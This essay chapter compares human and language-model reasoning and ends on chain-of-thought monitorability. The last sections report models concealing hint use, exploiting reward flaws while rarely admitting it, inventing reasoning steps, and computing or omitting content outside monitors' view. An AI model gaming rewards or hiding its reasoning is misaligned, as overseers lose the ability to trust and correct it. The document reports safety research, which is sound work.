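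Any finite reasoner needs shortcuts for deciding which beliefs to combine and which inferences to try. Cherniak argued that the order of difficulty of inferences need not be the same for every creature, so a step that is obvious to us could be hard for another mind, and vice versa. A person can hold only a few things in mind at once, and may do well to rely on familiar examples. A machine that can search a million records in a second has less need of familiar examples, but it might have trouble noticing that two records describe the same truck. The person and the machine could accept the same logic and still make quite different mistakes. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models make the same mistakes as people.

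### Proofs that anyone can check

In mathematics, humans and AI models already work to the same standard, though they are very different reasoners. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in full detail, and its small core program, the kernel, checks every step. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents running its language model, Claude, had written 13 million lines in 11 days and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally suggested priorities but, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

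Unlike a calculator, the agents made mistakes and corrected them as they worked. On the third day, one agent dropped its planned route to a result because another had spotted a false claim in it. On the eighth, an agent misremembered a number, noticed that it didn't fit a formula, and corrected it. The kernel checks only the finished steps, so these mistakes don't affect whether the proof is valid. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a project to formalize a more modern proof, ran the code through a checker himself and reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that "it checks out".

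The same standard also exposes human mistakes. In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and found many small errors in the published work, along with 34 problems that were more noteworthy. For one theorem, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes using a different approach to avoid a faulty published argument. It would be strange to say that the old argument was valid for humans but invalid for machines.

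Lean can also accept an invalid proof. In July 2026, someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture is that if we keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, we always reach 1.) The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, according to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers fixed the kernel and rejected the disproof. In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another bug, outside the kernel, that made Lean treat an empty piece of text as equal to a non-empty one. Since anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, this bug allowed a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. That "proof" needs an extra axiom that Anthropic's proof doesn't use.

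Anthropic's proof uses Lean's three standard axioms, and one of them, the axiom of choice, helps to establish excluded middle in Lean. Koenders (2020) notes in *Intuitionism in Lean* that most of Lean's mathematical library assumes excluded middle. An intuitionist might therefore not accept this proof of the theorem, but could still check that the theorem follows from those axioms by Lean's rules.

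All this is only weak evidence about minds with no human background. Claude learned mathematics from human writing, people designed Lean, and Buzzard found that the proof faithfully follows the early literature and adds nothing to it. A mind that had never read a human proof might start from other axioms and find our theorems uninteresting. We could still check its proofs if we could learn its notation but, like Nagel's nine-year-olds, we might be unable to learn it.

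## Do language models make the same reasoning errors as people?

The argument "all flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is easy to accept because its conclusion is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. The same reasoning would make mice insects, because all insects need oxygen and so do mice.

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. Psychologists call it a content effect when people judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. In 1983, Jonathan Evans and colleagues found that people accepted invalid syllogisms about 90 percent of the time if the conclusions were believable. People also reject some valid syllogisms, such as "all mammals walk, whales are mammals, so whales walk", because the conclusion is absurd, though this effect is weaker.

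If language models make the same reasoning errors as people, that is some evidence that they reason as we do. It also makes them harder to supervise, because a manager checking an agent's reasoning will tend to miss the errors she is inclined to make herself.

### Four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a harder test in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards do you need to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other"? You need the D, since any number but 3 on its back would break the rule. You also need the 7, since a D on its back would break the rule. Most people choose the D and the 3, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule.

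Fewer than one person in ten picks the right pair, and even among mathematicians, fewer than half do. People do much better when the same problem is put in a familiar setting. If the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

People get the letters and numbers task wrong partly because of matching bias, a tendency to pick whatever the rule mentions. If the rule is that a card with a D does *not* have a 3 on the other side, people still pick the D and the 3, which are the correct choices for that rule.

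Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave newly written syllogisms and card problems to people and to models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Both people and models did better when the content supported the logic. On the syllogisms, the models were more confident about problems that people answered quickly. But on the card problems, the models made fewer matching errors than people and more often chose a card that the rule didn't apply to.

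*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) also found that language models reason partly like people. The best PaLM 2 model drew correct conclusions about 75 percent of the time, against roughly 50 percent for people, and it had trouble with problems that people also find hard. From "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", for example, people overwhelmingly conclude that no artists are chemists. The premises imply only that some chemists are not artists, an answer that 3 percent of people gave. The models also made this error and others like it. But when nothing followed from the premises, the models almost never said so. People are also reluctant to give that answer, but they give it far more often than the models did.

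Newer models, trained to write out long reasoning, do much better on the card task but still show the content effect. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested four of them on rules about duties, such as "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves". Three scored at least 97.5 percent. On arbitrary rules about numbers and letters, they scored between 52.5 and 70 percent. People show a similar gap, but most score lower. These three models' errors were only partly human-like, since on the arbitrary rules they leaned toward cards that the rule did not mention.

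Psychologists generally expect people to find it easier to reason about what is obligatory or permitted than about what is certain or possible. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on both kinds of reasoning and found that whether the models showed the same advantage depended on the task.

### A reversal that wasn't

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, reported what looks like the opposite of the human pattern, in which belief usually outweighs logic. They gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models and asked whether each conclusion followed. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 99.6 percent of the time. They then marked the same answers against whether each conclusion was believable, and the model scored 51.7 percent. They concluded that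 the best models excel at logical form but struggle with plausibility.

The models were not asked to judge what was plausible. The two answer keys agree on 82 of the 160 problems, so a perfect logician would score 51 percent on the second key. The low score means only that the model followed its instructions.

The same experiment included a more direct measure of belief bias. Twelve of the 14 models did better when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted, and the other two did worse. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, in the same direction as people's bias. This measure is also flawed, because half the problems used made-up words such as "blargs" and the scoring treated their conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 problems where logic and belief "agreed" were invalid arguments, while 58 of the other 78 were valid. A program that answered "incorrect"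 every time would therefore appear to have a belief bias of 52 points.

The two apparent exceptions had the opposite tendency. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, accepted 93 percent of the valid arguments but also more than half of the invalid ones. Correcting for such tendencies with the published accuracy figures removes both reversals and shrinks the average bias to about 4 points. These results are therefore not good evidence that any model has the reverse of the human bias. They do strongly suggest that the best models had almost no bias on simple syllogisms, since four of them got at least 97 percent right even when logic and belief conflicted.

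### Where validity and plausibility meet

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used a measure that avoids this problem. They gave ten Qwen and Gemma models 1,280 syllogisms about things like labradors, dogs and canines. Half had true conclusions and half had false ones, such as "some dogs are cats". They measured how much a believable conclusion helped with valid arguments and how much it hurt with invalid ones, then averaged the two, so that a general habit of answering "valid" or "invalid" largely cancels out.

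When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, it recognized every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61 percent of those with a false one. It rejected 98 percent of invalid arguments with false conclusions and 67.5 percent of those with true ones. The content effect, which is the average of these two gaps, was about 35 points. The effect fell to about 10 points when the model wrote out its reasoning first. For Qwen3-14B, a newer model, the effect fell from 21 points to 1.

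The researchers also looked for the source of the effect inside the models. A neural network's activity at each layer can be written as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. The researchers found the average point when a model answered "valid" and the average point when it answered "invalid", and used the direction from one to the other to represent validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, by having the models judge whether single statements were true.

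The two directions were similar, scoring between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two main models on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The direction for harmlessness and another control scored close to 0. Pushing a model's activity along the plausibility direction could flip its judgment of whether an argument was valid. Models whose two directions were more similar also tended to have larger content effects.

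A correction that separated the two judgments cut the content effect in Qwen2.5-32B from 35 points to 7. Accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 percent, so the model made nearly as many mistakes as before, but they no longer depended much on whether the conclusion was believable.

Writing out the reasoning reduced the errors, but the two directions stayed about as similar as before. The model seems to remain confused but work around it, much as a person who knows a mistake is likely might draw a diagram to avoid it.

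Longer reasoning does not reliably remove biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models from four families with similar models that answered directly, on 30 problems designed to reveal human biases. The reasoning models were no less biased. On average, every model leaned away from the usual human errors, except for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it.

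### The soup on the table

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested reasoning with ordinary situations instead of the syllogisms common in textbooks. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Asked whether the soup gets warmer or colder, people tend to answer "warmer", although it should get colder because it isn't on the stove. People also make more mistakes about whether a painting to the north of Ali is still to the north after Ali turns around than they do about a city.

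The experiment covered 142 people, 46 models and 433 problems of this kind. People got 71 percent right. The model whose errors best matched theirs, Gemma-4-12b, got 61 percent. Its pattern of successes and failures across types of problem had a correlation of 0.89 with the human pattern, where 1 would be a perfect match. Changing a single word could greatly affect the results. In a follow-up, 79 percent of people realized that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1 percent realized it about stew.

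A second group tended to repeat their errors, and even justified them, when they were shown the missed questions again, so these were not just lapses of attention. But some of the errors may be sensible guesses about what the writer meant. If a story mentions a stove and a stew, most of us assume that the stove has something to do with the stew.

Studdiford and Lupyan then asked which parts of the models made them resemble people. They examined attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. For each problem they wrote some variants that changed a relevant detail, such as north to south, and others that changed an irrelevant one, such as the painting to a mountain. They copied the activity of one head at a time from the model's processing of a variant into its processing of the original problem and watched how its answer changed. This let them identify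 heads that responded mostly to the relevant structure and others that responded mostly to the incidental content.

Switching off the content-sensitive heads quickly destroyed the resemblance to human answers. Switching off the structure-sensitive heads reduced it less than switching off random heads did. The researchers found this across the 15 models they analyzed this way, and concluded that these models answer like people because they match patterns of content, and that people probably do much the same.

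The experiment supports the claim about models better than the claim about people, because it disabled heads only in models. Removing the content-sensitive heads also made the models less accurate, so some of the lost resemblance to human answers may come from damage to something the models need for reasoning in general. The best models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90 and 87 percent, and their answers resembled human ones less because they avoided many human mistakes.

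### Similar mistakes on different problems

Language models and people may make the same kinds of errors but on different problems. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of colored grids illustrate a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, compared wrong answers from over a thousand people with those of two models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. They used another language model to search for short programs that would produce exactly the same wrong grid, and found one for about half of the errors.

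When inferring a puzzle's rule from examples, both people and models often settled on a rule that was simpler than the correct one and fit only some of the examples. In one puzzle, the correct rule is to color the rarest shape red and the others blue. A common wrong answer colors the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. GPT-OSS-120B's wrong rules were simpler when it reasoned less. On a sample of shared puzzles, a statistical test could barely distinguish the more accurate models' errors from human ones.

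People and models mostly failed on different puzzles. The correlation between which puzzles people found hard and which a model found hard was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models. People more often forgot a single coloring step, while models more often added arithmetic that didn't belong. The programs describe the rule behind an answer, not how anyone arrived at it, so they don't show whether people and models search for rules in the same way.

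### Errors that people rarely make

Several language models have ranked 9.11 above 9.9, a mistake that children learning decimals also make. This well-known error looks odd mainly because it comes from systems that can handle much harder mathematics. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to tokens, the chunks into which software cuts text before a model processes it. The software may cut 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". The model may then rank 9.11 higher because 11 is more than 9. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which a small Qwen model compared 9.11 with 9.8 and concluded that .11 must be larger because 11 is greater than 8.

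Models have also struggled to count the Rs in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that the model receives the word as one or more chunks rather than as separate letters. This can't fully explain the errors, because *CharBench* (2025) found that success at counting letters depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the software had split the word.

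Language models also miscount whole items in a list. According to *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion connections answered "12" for 85 percent of the 11-item lists in one test, and its answers generally skewed toward even numbers. A tired person might also miscount 11 items, but would be as likely to say 10 as 12 and probably wouldn't keep repeating the same wrong answer.

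Other arithmetic errors are harder to classify. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports that when the model Llama 3 8B added several numbers, its wrong answers were usually off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. People would rarely make that error when estimating the total in their heads, but they would often make it by slipping in one column on paper.

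The newest evidence suggests that language models still have trouble counting letters. In November 2025, leading models could count the Rs in "strawberry", but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows them failing on misspelled and invented words, and shows signs that developers had trained them on the strawberry question. TechRadar (2026) reported that ChatGPT's official account announced on April 28, 2026, that the chatbot could finally pass the strawberry test, and that users soon found it failed on "cranberry". The Argument later described ChatGPT miscounting the Ns in the days of the week (there are three), at a time when models were already solving historic problems in mathematics. The published examples of the decimal error mostly involve small models from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current ones. None of these tests covers the strongest models of late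 2026.

We should also check whether people make the same error before we call it peculiar to machines. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked each model whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Only 11 of the 53 models got this right on a single try, and only five got it right ten times out of ten. Of 10,000 people given the same choice, 28.5 percent also said they would walk.

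### Why the errors overlap

The simplest explanation is that models pick up our errors by learning from human writing, which contains bad arguments. A model might even get a question wrong because it is simulating a person who would. Imitation probably accounts for some of the likeness, but it doesn't explain the answers about soup and stew well. Few people can have written down their wrong answers to such questions, let alone different ones for stew and coffee.

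Another possible explanation is that people and models share a mechanism. Both may reach conclusions by matching a situation, including its content, to familiar ones rather than by extracting its logical form. The experiments on attention heads and the overlap between validity and plausibility both fit this explanation. But people and models mostly fail on different ARC puzzles, which suggests that the mechanism is not the same in detail.

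People and models could also arrive at similar answers by different routes, much as sharks and dolphins separately evolved similar shapes for moving fast through water. Any reasoner with limited time may benefit from trusting believable conclusions, because most of the conclusions it comes across are true. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that something like this happens in training. Most valid arguments in print also have true premises, so a model rarely encounters a valid argument for something false and may learn to treat validity and truth as the same thing. It could acquire a content effect this way even if its training text contained no human reasoning errors.

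This last explanation fits the whole pattern best. It predicts that people and language models will make the same errors where a shortcut works because of how the world is, and different errors where those depend on how each processes information, as when a model splits text into tokens. It still allows for a shared mechanism if we describe the mechanism loosely enough, just as sharks and dolphins both swim by sweeping their tails, although a shark's tail moves from side to side and a dolphin's moves up and down.

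### An experiment that could decide

Lampinen and colleagues suggested changing what models learn from and seeing whether the content effect survives. To separate the explanations, researchers could train copies of one model on three versions of the same text:

- ordinary human writing;
- the same writing with its invalid arguments corrected, but with valid arguments still usually leading to true conclusions;
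- the corrected writing with enough valid arguments for false conclusions added that believability is no longer a clue to validity.

If the models are copying our mistakes, the content effect should largely disappear in the second version. If it disappears only in the third, it comes from the link between truth and validity. If it survives all three, it probably comes from how such networks learn. Finding every bad argument in a huge body of text would be hard, but the models could be small, since Bertolazzi and colleagues found content effects in models with as few as 4 billion connections.

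Training a model can't show whether people use the same mechanism, so a further test would have to include people. Researchers could write new everyday problems and give people either three seconds or a minute for each, while a model answers either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. Both would presumably do better with more time. If they share a mechanism, they should improve on the same problems, and the activity of the model's content-sensitive heads should predict which ones before any person has seen them. Improvement on different problems would probably mean that people and the model use different mechanisms.

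## Do the computations inside a model resemble human thought?

Two minds can make the same mistake for different reasons, so comparing their answers is limited evidence of whether they think alike. Researchers can compare them more directly by tracing a calculation inside a model from question to answer. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, writes of "intellect we don't fully understand". That is a fair description of large models as a whole, but researchers understand a few small parts of them very well.

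### A clock with 113 hours

Five hours after ten o'clock, it is three o'clock. To add on a clock face, we count the hours and start again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, where 100 plus 20 makes 7.

The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, so it had only memorized its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the other sums right too.

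The researchers worked out the method the network had learned by studying the strengths of its connections. The network places each number on a circle, like the tip of a clock hand, and adds two numbers by adding their angles, using rules from trigonometry such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. It then compares the result with the position of each possible answer by taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and lower for anything else.

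A single circle would not be reliable. On one of the network's circles, each hour moves the hand 14/113 of a full turn. Eight hours move it 112/113 of a turn, almost back to where it started, so an answer that is eight too high scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network therefore uses four more circles, on which an hour moves the hand 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a turn. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is eight too high scores about 1.4, because the five cosines all peak at the right answer and partly cancel out elsewhere.

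To check this account, the researchers removed parts of the network's activity. The network did no better than chance when they removed the five waves, but slightly better than before when they removed the other 95 percent of possible waves.

The network adds using trigonometry, which nobody had shown it. People don't usually add this way, though an engineer who works with radio signals would recognize the method. Anyone can check the network's answers by the same standard we use for our own.

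Networks don't all learn exactly the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led to different mechanisms, but argues that one abstract algorithm underlies them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) takes the circles as established and studies how they arise from random starting connections.

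Language models contain similar structures. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, like a circle stretched into a spiral staircase. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices much as the clock network does. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, describes an addition module that splits 6 + 8 into smaller problems. On clocks with 2, 5 and 10 hours, the answers are 0, 4 and 4. Those answers fit 4 and 24 as well as 14, so the module needs further circles to identify 14.

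### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A large language model is much harder to trace than a network that only does addition. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replace parts of such a model with more interpretable components that approximate the originals. This lets them follow which components activate which others as the model produces an answer.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) used this method to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model does two calculations in parallel. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

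When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They found no sign that Claude had used this method. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

The component that adds a 6 and a 9 also works outside arithmetic problems. It becomes active in a table of astronomical observations, where one period starts at minute 6 and the earlier ones lasted about 39 minutes, so the next entry should be minute 45. It also helps Claude predict the year in a citation from a journal's volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the component that adds two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

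Some of this resembles how people add. Most of us have memorized the sums of single digits, and a shopper might well think "a bit over 90, and it ends in 5". Handling the last digit separately might explain why Llama 3 8B, a different model, tends to be off by an exact multiple of 10 when it gets a sum wrong.

Other traces look more like ordinary thinking. When Claude is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activates a representation of Texas and then uses it to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced "Texas" with "California" inside the model, it answered "Sacramento". When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it picks a possible rhyme before it starts the second line. One of its lines was going to end in "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that idea, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

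Anthropic notes that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short questions, and that a person needs several hours to understand the result. The method may also make the model seem more humanlike than it is, because researchers look for components they can name and will mostly report those.

### People misreport their reasons too

People give false accounts of their own thinking too, much as Claude does when it explains its arithmetic. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many examples in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their own experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but none mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have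 made a difference, nearly all denied it.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behavior by using the same general beliefs as an onlooker to find a plausible cause, rather than by looking inward. In several experiments, people who had only read about a situation gave much the same explanations as those who had been in it. Claude's "carry the 1" explanation fits this account, since most of us would guess that anybody had added 36 and 59 that way.

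People describe their thinking more reliably when they report a deliberate procedure as they carry it out. For example, a child who says "carry the one" while adding is usually doing that step. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that thinking aloud during a task gives better evidence than explaining oneself afterward.

So if the wholesaler's agent tells the manager on Friday why it chose a supplier on Tuesday, she should treat the explanation much as she would a colleague's. It may be sincere, in whatever sense applies to a machine, and still be wrong. The notes the agent wrote while choosing are better evidence.

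### Do different networks form the same picture of the world?

Anthropic also asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time, and the model then put the answer into the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

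Separate models may also be growing more alike, according to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) by Minyoung Huh and colleagues. A photograph of a beagle and a sentence about one come from the same world, so a network that learns to predict photographs and another that learns to predict text may end up representing that world in similar ways. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Two prisoners watching shadows on different walls could work out that the same objects cast them.

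Testing this requires a way to compare two networks. Each represents an input as a long list of numbers, but we can't compare the lists directly, because the same position may stand for different things in each. We can instead compare which inputs each network places close together. Suppose we give a vision model about a thousand photographs and a language model their captions. For each photograph and its caption, we find the ten nearest neighbors in each model and count how many are the same. For example, spaniels might be among a beagle's nearest neighbors in both models. The more neighbors the models share, the more similarly they represent the items.

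Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. This means that, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbors were the same in both models. With a thousand items, random lists would share about one neighbor in a hundred, so the models did agree, though not much. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. They also acknowledged that networks may be alike partly because the people who build them have similar aims and equipment.

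Later tests gave mixed results. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a system to translate between the representations of different text models without showing it any matching pairs. This would be very hard if the models organized texts in unrelated ways. But the models had all learned from similar kinds of text, so we can infer little from the result about a mind that learned from different kinds of data.

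In 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić reported that some measures of similarity rise because networks get bigger. When they corrected for this, most of the overall convergence disappeared, although the networks still tended to agree about which items were neighbors. Also in 2026, Koepke and colleagues found that agreement fell sharply when they compared photographs and captions using millions of items instead of a thousand. The remaining agreement was mostly coarse. For example, two models might both group dogs together but disagree about which dogs are most alike.

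### Comparing models with people and brains

One way to compare how models and people represent objects is to ask which of three is the odd one out. Du and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million such judgments about 1,854 objects from language models, including some that also process images. They could account for the judgments with 66 dimensions, many of which made sense to people, such as whether something is an animal or a food. These dimensions corresponded to patterns of activity in parts of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and places.

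Doerig and colleagues (2025) used brain scans of people looking at photographs of everyday scenes. A language model given only captions of the scenes produced representations that predicted activity in the viewers' visual areas. We would expect this kind of result if Huh's hypothesis is right.

However, accurate predictions can have a mundane explanation. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reexamined a popular set of brain recordings from people reading text. Scans taken close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is reading. If researchers randomly choose which scans to use for fitting their predictions and which for testing them, they can predict a test scan well from the scans just before and after it. A simple feature that captured only closeness in time did better than the language models.

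AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) compared models with the brain's language areas throughout training. The resemblance grew early, as the models learned grammar, then leveled off while they continued to gain knowledge and reasoning ability. This suggests that the similarity has more to do with processing sentences than with thinking about what they mean. It also gives no reason to expect that a more capable model will resemble the brain more closely.

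Even if a model represented the world exactly as humans do, we still would not know what it uses that representation for, because the same knowledge can serve harmless or harmful goals.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Some machine concepts may have no human counterpart yet. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Nanda and colleagues cite research in which it picked up many human chess concepts early in training and later reinvented human opening theory. But AlphaZero became much stronger than any human player, so it had presumably learned some things that people didn't know.

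Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for these in AlphaZero. They searched for patterns that separated its internal activity for the lines of play it preferred from its activity for worse ones. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples and if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

Four top grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated these concepts. Next, they studied the moves AlphaZero would have played and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better than they had at the start, though nobody had given them a definition or even a name for what they were learning.

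The experiment had four players and no comparison group, so the improvement may partly reflect practice with this type of puzzle. The researchers had also removed any concept that the weaker program couldn't learn, so the grandmasters never saw the ones that were hardest to teach. The experiment suggests that people can learn some ideas from a machine that had no human teachers, but we can't tell from it how many.

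### How far can we trust written reasoning?

Most people who supervise an AI agent can't trace its internal activity, but they may be able to read its chain of thought. The written steps can help the model reach its answer, because it reads each one before producing the next. Anthropic found that Claude's written steps sometimes matched its computation and sometimes didn't. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote that it had found the square root of 64, and tracing confirmed that it had. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, which Claude couldn't easily calculate, it claimed to have done a calculation, but tracing found no sign of it. If the user suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backward from it and invented steps to reach it.

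In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how common such omissions are. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had probably used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

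The same researchers also trained models on exercises with a flaw that rewarded certain wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 percent of the time. In five of the six exercises, they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2 percent of the time.

These models resemble the shoppers with the stockings, who were also influenced by something they didn't mention. But a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. On a harder task, it may need to write out its steps to make progress, and those steps are then more likely to reveal what it is doing. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues call written reasoning an imperfect but promising way to spot an intention to misbehave, and warn that developers could lose it through the way they train their models.

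A chain of thought can be hard to read even if the model isn't leaving anything out. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, has read a great deal of models' reasoning. Techno 之王 (2026) reports in *人类，越来越难理解AI* that Schoen saw words such as "craft", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" become far more common during training than they are in ordinary English. Schoen estimates that they had roughly their usual meaning about a third of the time, and the rest of the time nobody could be sure what they meant. In one case, the phrase "disclaimer illusions" appeared in the middle of a math problem, and the model carried on. Schoen thinks this happens because nothing in training pushes the reasoning to remain standard English. People's private notes drift into shorthand for the same reason, though we can usually ask the person who wrote them what they mean.

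### Thinking without writing it down

A model can also do useful work that never appears in its text. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on artificial tasks such as multiplying four-digit numbers. They found that many could perform extra computation with no readable trace, which raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, though models gain far more from writing out their reasoning. The same paper cites evidence that researchers can sometimes read a model's final answer from its internal activity well before the written reasoning reveals it. In those cases, the later steps may serve more to present the answer than to find it.

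The newest models can do much more without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models before their release. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took. Few people could do 40 minutes of competition mathematics in their heads, so in this respect the models are becoming less like us as they improve.

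OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, helps explain the trend. Models that predict text better after pretraining are also better at reasoning without writing, and some changes to their internal design also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can improve a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect indicators of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent.

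In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented poor control as reassuring. By December, AISI had found recent models better than earlier ones at leaving out particular content when instructed to, 凤凰网科技 reports, though they still had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this without being asked. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on AISI's tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

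Supervisors can also monitor a model's internal activity. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026), Ferreira, Aziz and Titov studied small models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. They trained a simple detector on the models' internal activity, and it could often detect when a model had relied on a hint. On some tasks it did about as well as monitors that read ordinary written reasoning. But these models had only about a billion connections, and the researchers knew exactly what they were looking for. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI judges that other methods can't yet fully replace readable reasoning.

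Developers can also train models to write reasoning that is easier to follow. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries more information about its eventual answer. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, and all three improved. How well we can follow a machine's thinking therefore depends partly on what its developers reward, and the wholesaler could reasonably ask about that before giving an agent control of its orders.

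## Does intelligence bring human values with it?

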